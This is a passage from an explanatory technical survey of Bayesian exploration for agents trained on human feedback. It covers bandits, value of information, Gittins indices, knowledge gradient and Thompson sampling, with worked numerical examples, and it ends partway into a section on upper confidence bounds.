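# Bayesian exploration in agents that learn from human feedback

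## Learning a reward from people: the problem and the vocabulary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways that people prefer. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce behaviour that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT made the method famous, and it is now one of several stages in training language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that RLHF is used for the style of answers and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while other methods are used for tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

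Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert says that getting the most out of them can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so it matters which samples people judge. Exploration means choosing what to try or ask in order to learn. In Bayesian exploration, the agent (the system that acts and learns) keeps a probability distribution over what people might want and uses its uncertainty to decide what to try or ask. The basic ideas are much older than language models, and they are easiest to explain with a casino example.

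### The bandit problem

A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", each with its own unknown average payout. The gambler can learn about a machine only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine takes the place of a play on a better one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes this conflict as a balance between staying with the option that has paid best so far (exploitation) and trying others that might pay more in future (exploration).

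Suppose a machine pays 1 with a fixed probability θ, which the gambler does not know, and otherwise pays nothing. A Bayesian gambler starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each play. The revised distribution, called the posterior, describes what the gambler believes given the evidence so far.

The Beta distributions are a convenient family when each outcome is a success or a failure. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gives the updating rule. A success turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b), and a failure turns it into Beta(a, b + 1).

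A machine that nobody has played starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on its payout rate θ, so its expected payout rate is 0.5. It pays on the first play. Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior by θ, the probability of that success, and rescales the result to the density 2θ, which is Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3. On the second play the machine pays nothing, so the rule multiplies by 1 − θ and rescales to 6θ(1 − θ), which is Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. The mean has returned to its starting value, but the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.22, and rates close to 0 or 1 have become implausible because the machine has both paid and failed to pay.

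That remaining spread is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. It is different from noise, because a gambler who knew for certain that θ was 0.6 would have no epistemic uncertainty and still could not predict the next play.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, use an example with three actions to show why the distinction matters. With uniform priors, the agent's record leads to these posteriors:

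| Action | Successes / trials | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 1,000 | Beta(601, 401) | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 400 / 1,000 | Beta(401, 601) | 0.40 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 2 / 5 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.43 | 0.175 |

A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest mean, will pick action 1 more or less forever. But action 3 has about an 18% chance of being the best of the three, so an agent with thousands of plays ahead of it should try it more. Action 2 has a mean similar to action 3's but isn't worth trying again, because a thousand plays have made it almost certain that it is worse than action 1. Adding some random choices to a greedy agent helps only partly. Russo and colleagues point out that random exploration tries action 2 as often as action 3, so half of the exploration is wasted here, and the wasted share grows with the number of actions that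 are almost certainly not the best.

The usual measure of such waste is regret: the reward lost, summed over time, by not taking the best action from the start. If μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ with subscript j(t) is that of the action taken at time t, then the total expected regret after T steps, as *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) has it, is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{j(t)}$$

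Suppose three untried actions have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the agent starts with the worst. If that action succeeds twice, its posterior mean rises to 0.75 while the other two stay at 0.5. A greedy agent then keeps choosing it and has no reason to switch as the estimate settles towards 0.7. Each step adds 0.2 to the agent's regret, which amounts to 200 lost successes over a thousand steps. Russo and colleagues simulated this problem ten thousand times and found that the greedy agent's average regret per step did not fall to zero.

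Some regret is unavoidable, because an agent has to try inferior actions to learn that they are inferior. The standard benchmark is total regret over T rounds that grows like the logarithm of T, and no algorithm that does well across bandit problems in general can beat that rate. If an agent gets stuck on the wrong action, its regret grows in proportion to T.

### When nobody can write the reward down

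A slot machine's payout can be used directly as a reward, but most things people want from an AI system have no such ready-made measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. If a simple approximation is used instead, the robot may score well on it without doing what anyone wanted.

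People cannot demonstrate every task to an agent. For example, they cannot easily show a robot with many non-human joints how to move. Scoring everything the agent does as it learns would take too much of people's time when learning requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward function to a modest number of human judgments and trained the agent on the fitted function. In their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

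The judgments were comparisons. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a comparison as explicit, relative feedback on several instances of behaviour, from someone who only observes. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred. Lambert stresses a further advantage for text, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

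A comparison does not reveal a reward, though. It reveals which of two rewards is probably higher, and getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, with r(x, y) for the reward of a response, the probability that a person prefers y is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

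If the two rewards are equal, a person is equally likely to prefer either option. If y's reward is higher by 1, the person prefers y with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Two properties of the formula matter for exploration. First, choices depend only on the difference in reward. Rewards of 3 and 2 produce the same choices as 103 and 102, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Second, the curve flattens as the difference grows. Increasing the difference from 5 to 6 raises the probability of choosing the better response only from 99.3% to 99.8%, which would take a great many answers to detect. Comparing a response with a much worse one therefore reveals little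 about how good the better one is.

### The two-stage pipeline

For a language model, the policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions) is the model that writes the responses. The policy receives a prompt and produces one complete response, which ends the episode. Both Lambert and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore treat RLHF as a bandit problem in which the whole response is a single action. This bandit problem is unusual because there are more possible responses than any agent could try, and the agent never observes the reward of any of them.

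Ouyang and colleagues used the now-standard procedure to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. That model is the reference policy, written π_ref. The rest happens in order:

1. **Sample responses.** For each prompt in a collection, the reference policy generates two responses.
2. **Collect choices.** A person reads both and picks one.
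3. **Fit a reward model.** A neural network learns to give each response a score such that the differences in score predict the choices.
4. **Train the policy.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The name "two-stage" refers to fitting the reward model and then the policy. Developers often show people more than two responses at a time. The labellers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, picked the best of four, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those pairs are not independent evidence, and when the team shuffled them into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single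 pass.

The choices are noisy as well. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. (The match with the 73% above is a coincidence. Two people who each pick the better response 73% of the time, independently, agree on only about 61% of pairs.)

To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the data, where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response higher by 1. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choice 69.6% of the time for labellers whose choices were not in the training data, not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

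With the fitted reward model r̂ in hand, the last step looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty on it is β × log 10, or 2.3β. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the score by 0.23. When the rewards of two responses differ by that much, people prefer the higher-reward one about 56% of the time. The average of the log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy but limits how much training can raise the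 score. The penalty is needed because r̂ is only an estimate, and a policy trained hard enough against an estimate will exploit its errors.

### Where exploration comes in

Of the four steps, only the sampling of responses determines what gets explored. People can compare only the responses they see, so the reward model has evidence only about responses like those. Fitting the reward model and training the policy both use evidence that has already been collected.

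Agents usually don't deliberately choose which two responses a person will compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call this passive exploration. The agent draws one response from the language model, keeps drawing until it gets a different one, and sends the two to a person. It picks the pair without using what it has learned about rewards or how sure it is. Any exploration comes from the randomness of the policy, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also emphasise in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, so a policy that always gave the same answer would produce nothing to compare.

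An agent can collect fresh feedback throughout training and still explore passively. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. Offline RLHF gathers all the comparisons on responses from the initial policy. Periodic RLHF stops at intervals, retrains the reward model and the policy on everything collected so far, and gathers the next comparisons on responses from the new policy. Online RLHF adjusts both models a little after every batch. Periodic and online RLHF help by showing people better responses as the policy improves. But in the paper's online version, the policy generates sixteen responses to each prompt and the algorithm picks two of them at random, so the exploration is still passive. The paper also tests a version that models its uncertainty about the reward and uses that uncertainty to select the pair.

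In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that most existing pipelines are still offline. They accept that passive exploration has brought real gains, but argue that it is inefficient where good responses rarely turn up by chance. If the policy produces an excellent answer to some kind of prompt once in 10,000 samples, and each query shows two samples, a labeller will see such an answer about once in 5,000 queries. Online training can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that after a little unfavourable feedback on some type of response, the policy may quickly stop producing it, even if better examples of that type exist. The greedy agent in the slot-machine example had the same problem with action 3.

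Passive exploration came after an early attempt at active exploration. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data, drew many candidate pairs of clips, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They wrote that an agent would ideally choose its queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, and they left that to future work.

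## Value of information: when an observation is worth its cost

An agent that can try an action, or put a question to someone, needs to know whether the answer will repay the trouble. The standard measure comes from decision analysis. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision after an observation, minus the expected value of the best decision now. If o is the outcome of the observation and U(a) the payoff of action a, then

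$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Ronald Howard developed the idea of the value of information into a general theory in 1966. He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal an unknown quantity exactly. The value of perfect information is what that revelation would be worth, and no real observation of the same quantity can be worth more.

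Some analysts define the value of information as the most that a decision-maker should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that this measure and the definition above always rank sources of information the same way across different decisions only if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Rewards that add up, as in bandit problems, meet that condition, so the definition above is sufficient here.

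### One trial, two trials, perfect information

A gambler has two slot machines. The first has a known average payout of 0.6. The second is untried, and its payout rate θ has a uniform prior with mean 0.5. If the gambler must choose now, the first machine is better and the decision is worth 0.6.

Suppose the gambler now gets one free trial of the second machine. With probability 0.5 it pays, its mean rises to 2/3, and the gambler switches to it. Otherwise, its mean falls to 1/3 and the gambler stays with the first machine. Deciding after the trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.633 on average, which is 0.033 more than deciding without it.

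A clairvoyant would tell the gambler θ itself. The gambler would then take the second machine whenever θ is above 0.6, which is worth

$$\int_0^{0.6} 0.6\,d\theta + \int_{0.6}^{1}\theta\,d\theta = 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68$$

Perfect information is worth 0.08.

Both figures are per decision, and the gambler can keep using the information for as long as the machines are available. With ten decisions to come, one trial is worth up to 0.33 and perfect information up to 0.8. With a hundred, they are worth up to 3.3 and 8. If the gambler can get a trial only by playing the second machine, the expected loss from not playing the first is 0.1. If the gambler learns nothing further after the trial, it breaks even with three later decisions and is worthwhile with four or more.

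The picture changes if the known machine pays 0.7. A success on the second machine still raises its mean only to 2/3, which is below 0.7, so the gambler would stay with the first machine whatever the trial showed. One trial is worth exactly nothing. Two trials are worth something: both succeed with probability 1/3, the mean rises to 0.75, and the gambler gains 0.05 by switching, for an average of 0.017. The same calculation for other numbers of free trials gives these values per later decision:

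| Free trials of the unknown machine | Known machine pays 0.6 | Known machine pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Perfect information | 0.080 | 0.045 |

An agent that considers only the value of the next observation will make the wrong choice in the right-hand column. Suppose that each trial costs 0.05 and that ten decisions remain. Two trials together cost 0.10 and return 0.17, but the first has no value on its own, so the agent runs neither.

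### Why free information is never worth less than nothing

A theorem explains why no entry in the table is negative. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and credits it to I. J. Good in 1967. Savage gave an earlier version, as did Raiffa and Schlaifer, and Frank Ramsey sketched one in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

Each pair of an outcome and an action has a figure, which is the probability of the outcome times the expected payoff of the action given that outcome. In the 0.6 example, success gives 0.333 for the unknown machine and 0.3 for the known one, and failure gives 0.167 and 0.3. An agent that decides now has to pick one machine for both outcomes, so it adds up each machine's figures and takes the larger total, max(0.5, 0.6) = 0.6. An agent that decides after the observation can pick the larger figure under each outcome and then add, which gives 0.333 + 0.3 = 0.633.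 A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. The two are equal when a single action is best under every outcome, as in the 0.7 case with one trial.

Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof. Observing must not change the thing observed, as it does in his example of a man who checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to update its beliefs correctly and to choose well afterwards. The theorem belongs to a decision theory in which actions are not themselves evidence about the state of the world, and it fails in theories that evaluate an act by what it indicates about the world. The agent also needs a single well-defined prior. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that information can have negative value for agents who cannot put definite probabilities on their uncertainty, depending on their attitude to that ambiguity.

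For the Bayesian agents considered here, then, only the cost of an observation can make it a bad idea.

### Planning over beliefs

Valuing an observation only one step ahead fails because it ignores what the agent could do with later observations. The exact solution accounts for them by treating the agent's belief as the state of a planning problem. Each play moves the agent from one posterior to another with a probability given by the current posterior, and the agent works backwards from the last play to find the best choice for every belief it might reach.

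With four plays in total, playing the 0.6 machine every time is worth 2.4. The agent could instead start with the unknown machine, which pays 0.5 on average.

- If it fails, the gambler returns to the known machine for the remaining three plays, worth 1.8.
- If it succeeds, its mean is 2/3 and the gambler plays it again. After a second success its mean is 0.75 and the last two plays are worth 1.5. After a failure its mean is back to 0.5, and the gambler plays the known machine twice for 1.2. The three plays are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067.

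The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 2.067 = 2.433. The one-step calculation gave a tie, with the gain from three later decisions just covering the cost of the trial, because it left out the gambler's option to switch back after a disappointing second play.

The difference is larger when the known machine pays 0.7. A one-step agent never tries the unknown machine, however many plays remain. The exact plan starts with the unknown machine if there are at least eleven plays in total.

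The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly. After 100 plays, there are about 177,000 possible records of successes and failures for two unknown machines, and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain that if each machine can be in m states, then n machines can be in mⁿ, and the work of planning grows with that number. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2023) calls the optimal policy basically intractable except at very small scales.

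### The case that Gittins solved

The explosion can be avoided in one important class of problems. In the 1970s John Gittins and David Jones showed that an agent can score each machine separately and always play the one with the highest score. This strategy is optimal if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a reward t plays from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

The number, called the Gittins index, answers a question about one machine at a time: how large a fixed payment per play would make the agent indifferent between that payment and the machine? Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it by giving the agent the option to retire. Let λ be the fixed payment and V(a, b) the advantage of having access to the machine when its posterior is Beta(a, b). Then

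$$V(a,b) = \max\left\{\frac{a}{a+b} - \lambda + \gamma\left[\frac{a}{a+b}V(a+1,b) + \frac{b}{a+b}V(a,b+1)\right],\; 0\right\}$$

The first option is to play once more and keep the right to stop later, and the second is to take the payment permanently. The index is the smallest λ at which V is zero, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

The unknown machine in the example has an index of 0.621 at γ = 0.75, according to values that *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces from Gittins's 1979 table. The index exceeds the machine's mean of 0.5 by the value of being able to learn. An agent with this discount factor should therefore choose the unknown machine over one with a known mean of 0.6, but not over one with a known mean of 0.7. At γ = 0.9 the index is about 0.703, so a more patient agent should choose the unknown machine even over the one with a mean of 0.7. *A Note on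 the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed beliefs, the index approaches an upper quantile of the agent's belief about the machine as patience increases further.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses a different problem to show how the index corrects one-step reasoning. An agent has a box containing a prize of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two others before taking a single prize. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5. Each is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected net gain of 1 against 0.6. But the agent can open the other box if the first is empty, which makes it better to start with box 2, for an expected net value of 11.4 against 11.3. A box's Gittins index is here the prize in hand at which opening it just breaks even. The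 index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so it correctly ranks box 2 first. Looking only one step ahead loses just 0.1 in this example, but Scully and Terenin cite a construction in which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The Gittins index is easier to compute than its reputation suggests. For machines that either give a reward or do not, Edwards calculated 5,151 indices in just over four minutes on one processor. The main limitation is that the problem must meet certain conditions, which Chakravorty and Mahajan list: the agent plays one machine at a time, the machines it does not play do not change, and the reward depends only on the machine in play. Gutin and Farias write in *Optimistic Gittins Indices* that the theory also depends on a fixed discount rate and does not appear to extend to minimising regret.

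Learning from human feedback badly violates the second condition, because when a person prefers one response to another, a reward model also changes its scores for many other responses. No response can then have its own index that stays fixed while the agent learns about the others, so the optimality proof no longer applies.

### One-step approximations

Most practical methods go back to looking one step ahead and try to limit the damage. The best known is the knowledge gradient. In its version for bandits, the agent assumes that its next play is the last one from which it will learn anything. It scores each action by

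$$\text{mean reward} + H \times \text{value of one trial}$$

where H is the number of later decisions, or γ/(1 − γ) if the agent discounts an endless future. That is the calculation that broke even at H = 3 in the 0.6 example.

*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that, when the aim is to pick the best option after a set number of measurements, the rule is optimal with one measurement and certain to find the best option as the number grows without limit. The second property is more reassuring with some kinds of noise than with others. In *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) prove that one trial of an apparently inferior action has zero value exactly when even the best possible result could not lift its mean above the current leader's. This happens easily with rewards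 of 0 or 1, as with the known 0.7 machine, but never with normally distributed rewards, because a single result can be arbitrarily good.

They also found a stranger error, in which the knowledge gradient picks a machine that is worse for both earning and learning. Suppose that one machine has the posterior Beta(1, 2), with mean 0.33, and another has Beta(1, 3), with mean 0.25. The first is the better choice on both counts because it has the higher mean and fewer observations. But a trial of it has a one-step value of zero because it cannot change the agent's ranking. Even a failure would only bring the first machine level with the second. A success on the second machine would raise its mean to 0.4, above the first machine's, so a trial there is worth 1/4 × (0.4 − 0.33) = 0.017. With more than five later decisions, the knowledge gradient therefore picks the second machine. The Gittins policy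 never makes that kind of choice.

These errors did little harm in Edwards and colleagues' tests with two machines and uniform priors. Even a purely greedy agent earned only 0.64% to 1.77% less reward than the Gittins policy, depending on the discount rate, and the knowledge gradient did better than the greedy agent. But when most machines had low payout rates, the knowledge gradient did worse than the greedy agent. Preventing it from choosing dominated machines recovered much of the loss. This weakness matters in practice because low success rates are common; Edwards and colleagues give advertising as an example.

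*Bayesian Q-learning*, a 1998 paper by Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and Stuart Russell, avoids the problem of worthless first trials in another way. Its agent acts in an environment with many states and keeps a probability distribution over each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward to expect from taking the action in a given state and acting well afterwards. The agent calculates what it would gain by learning an action's true Q-value. For an action that does not currently look best, the gain is the amount by which its true value exceeds the best-looking action's estimated value. For the best-looking action, it is the amount by which its true value falls short of the second-best action's estimate. Otherwise the gain is zero. The agent averages the gain over its beliefs, adds the result to the action's expected value, and takes the action with the highest total.

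The agent values one trial as if it gave perfect information. For the unknown machine against a known 0.7, this value is 0.045 per decision, while the knowledge gradient is zero. This is too high for a single trial, but it allows for what further trials might reveal. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) proves that when beliefs about the actions are independent, the one-step value of a trial never exceeds the value of learning the action's true mean. The proof does not extend to correlated actions, because a trial of one action can then provide useful information about another.

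### Information that changes no decision

Information gain measures how much an agent can expect to learn from an observation, which may differ from how much the observation is worth. It is the expected reduction in entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and is usually given in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

Information gain does not depend on the alternatives. The first trial of the unknown machine yields 0.28 bits about its payout rate whatever the other machine pays, but the trial is worth 0.033 per decision if the other machine pays 0.6 and would waste a play if that machine pays 0.99.

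Information gain and expected gain in reward can rank observations in opposite orders. Suppose that the known machine pays 0.6 and that machine A pays either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Finding out which yields one bit of information but no extra reward, because the gambler will not play A in either case. Machine B pays 0.5 with 95% probability and 0.9 with 5% probability. Finding out which yields only 0.29 bits, but it raises expected reward by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per decision, because the gambler will switch to B if it pays 0.9.

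*Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (Chen, Renders and colleagues, 2017) studies an automated agent that asks customers questions to help them fix faulty phones. Several faults may have the same remedy, so the agent has no reason to tell them apart. The method groups the possible sets of symptoms by the best decision for each and looks for questions that separate the groups. It stops when every remaining possibility calls for the same remedy, even if the cause is still uncertain. Finding the lowest-cost sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, but when the answers contain no noise, simple greedy rules provably come close to the optimum.

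Information gain can still be useful. In the 0.7 example, it is positive for the first trial even though the one-step value of information is zero, so an agent that pursued information gain would run that trial. Information-directed sampling weighs information gain against expected regret, and is designed to encourage such useful trials while avoiding wasteful ones.

### Deciding what to ask a user

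So far the observations have been payouts. An agent that does not know what a person wants can apply the same formula to asking a question. For each possible answer, it works out the posterior over the person's preferences and the best action under that posterior, then averages the expected values of those actions over the answers.

In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr describe a system that chooses which questions to ask a person about their preferences. It starts from a prior over the person's utility function, and it can learn that prior from other people's answers. At each step it asks the question with the highest value of information. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a set threshold, so the person doesn't have to describe their preferences in full.

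Noise in a person's answers takes away much of the value of asking. Suppose an assistant can follow plan A or plan B, and the plan the person prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. The assistant gives A a 70% chance of being the preferred plan, so acting now is worth 0.7, and knowing the preferred plan would add 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person names the preferred plan 73% of the time. If the person answers "B", the chance that B is preferred rises to 54%, so the assistant switches to B. Asking the question is worth 0.031, about a tenth of the value of perfect information.

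If the assistant starts out 80% confident in A, a single answer can't change its choice, so asking once is worth nothing. Asking twice would be worth 0.049 if the two errors are independent, because two answers of "B" would make it switch. This is the same problem as the 0.7 machine, except that a person gives the answers.

In 2010, Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier simplified the choice of questions that ask a user to pick a favourite from a set of options. If users answer without error, the most valuable set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the one whose best member for the user has the highest expected utility. A system can therefore choose its question by finding the best set to recommend, which is a much simpler computation. For users who make mistakes, Viappiani and Boutilier proved bounds on how much value this shortcut can lose.

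A robot in motion also has to decide when to ask the person a question. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, first train a robot on many versions of a task, each with its own reward function, so that it has a Q-value for every action under every version. While acting, the robot keeps a posterior over which version the person wants. At each step it considers pairs of actions it could ask the person to choose between, and computes how much it expects the answer to improve its next action. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds a threshold, and otherwise continues without asking.

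(The formula printed in the paper takes the best action separately under each reward function and only then averages. Taken literally, that makes every question worth exactly zero, because the average over all possible posteriors is just the prior. The robot has to average first and then choose one action, as the paper's description in words implies.)

The method looks ahead only partly. It underestimates how well the robot will do later because it assumes that the robot will ask nothing more, but it also overestimates this because it scores an action by averaging over policies that each know what the person wants. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors may partly cancel, but they offer no proof.

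In a test of the method, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car on a crowded highway. One comparison system asked at random, and another asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action. The value-of-information car asked 8.2 questions on average, against 8.8 for the random system and 10.3 for the uncertainty-based one. Among people who cared most about speed, it missed their preferred speed by 8%, against 11% and 15%. The value-of-information car never repeated a question at the very next step. The uncertainty-based car did so 8.5 times on average, because its uncertainty persisted after the person had answered.

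The study had few participants. They rated the value-of-information car higher than the uncertainty-based one on all five survey questions, but the difference was statistically significant only for whether the car asked at important moments. The system also assumes that the person answers instantly, which is a strong assumption in traffic. Myers and colleagues set its threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, so the threshold does not measure how much an interruption burdens the driver.

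## Thompson sampling and Bayesian upper confidence bounds

With Thompson sampling or Bayesian upper confidence bounds, an agent can explore well without calculating the value of an observation. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a random sample from its posterior and takes the action that is best under that sample. With Bayesian upper confidence bounds, it takes the action whose expected reward has the highest upper quantile under the posterior. Neither method plans ahead, so both need little computation even on problems where exact planning over beliefs is infeasible. They also work when feedback on one action changes the agent's beliefs about others, a case that the optimality proof for the Gittins index doesn't cover.

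### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Russo and colleagues recount that academics then largely ignored it for some eighty years, apart from a few who rediscovered it independently. Two articles in 2010 and 2011 showed how well it performed, and companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. In each round, the agent does four things:

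1. Draw one value θ̂ of the unknown quantities from the posterior.
2. Find the action that would have the highest expected reward if θ̂ were the truth.
3. Take that action and observe the outcome.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

A greedy agent differs only in the first line, where it uses the posterior mean instead of a random draw.

The three actions have records of 600 successes in 1,000 trials, 400 in 1,000, and 2 in 5. In one round, the agent might draw payout rates of 0.61, 0.39 and 0.72 and take action 3. In another, it might draw 0.59, 0.41 and 0.35 and take action 1. Over many draws from these posteriors, it would choose action 1 about 82% of the time, action 3 about 18% of the time, and action 2 almost never.

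Russo and colleagues warn against a common misreading of the first line, which is that the agent draws a plausible payout. It actually draws a plausible payout rate. Suppose thousands of plays have shown that a machine pays 1 in 40% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and the alternative is worth exactly 0.6. An agent that draws payout rates gets a number very close to 0.4 every time, so it chooses the alternative. If it drew payouts instead, it would get a 1 in 40% of rounds and would go on playing the worse machine in those rounds forever.

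The 18% is no accident, because it is also the probability that action 3 is the best of the three. Thompson sampling always picks each action with the probability that it is best, which is why some authors call it probability matching. The proof takes only a few lines. Given the history H, the agent's beliefs about the true θ follow the posterior, and the draw θ̂ comes from the same posterior. The best action A* depends on θ in exactly the way that the chosen action A depends on θ̂. The two actions therefore have the same distribution:

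$$P(A = a \mid H) = P(A^* = a \mid H)$$

Thompson sampling is practical because the agent never has to calculate these probabilities. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has 184,756 possible routes to work and doesn't know how long each road takes. Calculating the probability that each route is the fastest would take a lot of computation. With Thompson sampling, the commuter instead draws a travel time for every road and runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on those times. In their simulations, Thompson sampling quickly approached the performance of the best route, while agents that sometimes took a random route learned far more slowly.

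To use Thompson sampling, the agent needs a way to sample from the posterior and a way to optimise as if the sample were true. It doesn't need a formula for the posterior, since standard simulation methods can produce samples without one.

### Tasks with many steps

In many tasks, an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. The agent is then uncertain about both the rewards and how the environment responds to each action. Thompson sampling extends to these tasks if the agent divides its experience into episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a model of the environment from the posterior, with a reward and a set of transition probabilities for every action in every state. It computes the best plan for that model, follows the plan until the episode ends, and then updates the posterior with everything it observed.

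Drawing a new model at every step can work very badly, even though the agent learns something at every step. Russo and colleagues show this with a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor and can move one place left or right at each step. A reward is at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right, and an episode is just long enough for the agent to reach an end.

Suppose each end is ten steps away and an episode lasts ten steps. An agent that draws one model per episode acts throughout the episode as if the reward were at one end, say the left. It walks there and learns within one episode which end has the reward. An agent that redraws at every step can change direction each time, so its path is a random walk. It reaches an end only if all ten steps go in the same direction, which happens in one episode out of 512. If the distance and the episode length are both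 twenty steps, the chance falls to one in 524,288.

This kind of exploration succeeds only after a run of consistent choices, and redrawing destroys the consistency. Russo and colleagues also simulated the corridor with an agent that started out knowing much less about its environment. Redrawing at every step was less disastrous there but still worse than drawing once per episode, and the disadvantage grew with the corridor's length. Drawing once per episode also takes less computation, because the agent plans only once per episode. The problem does not arise in the usual treatment of language models, where a whole response counts as one action.

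### Bayesian upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is the highest value that an unknown quantity could plausibly have. An agent that always takes the action with the highest bound chooses either a good action or one it knows little about. Trying a little-known action gives the agent information, and the bound falls if the action turns out to be poor.

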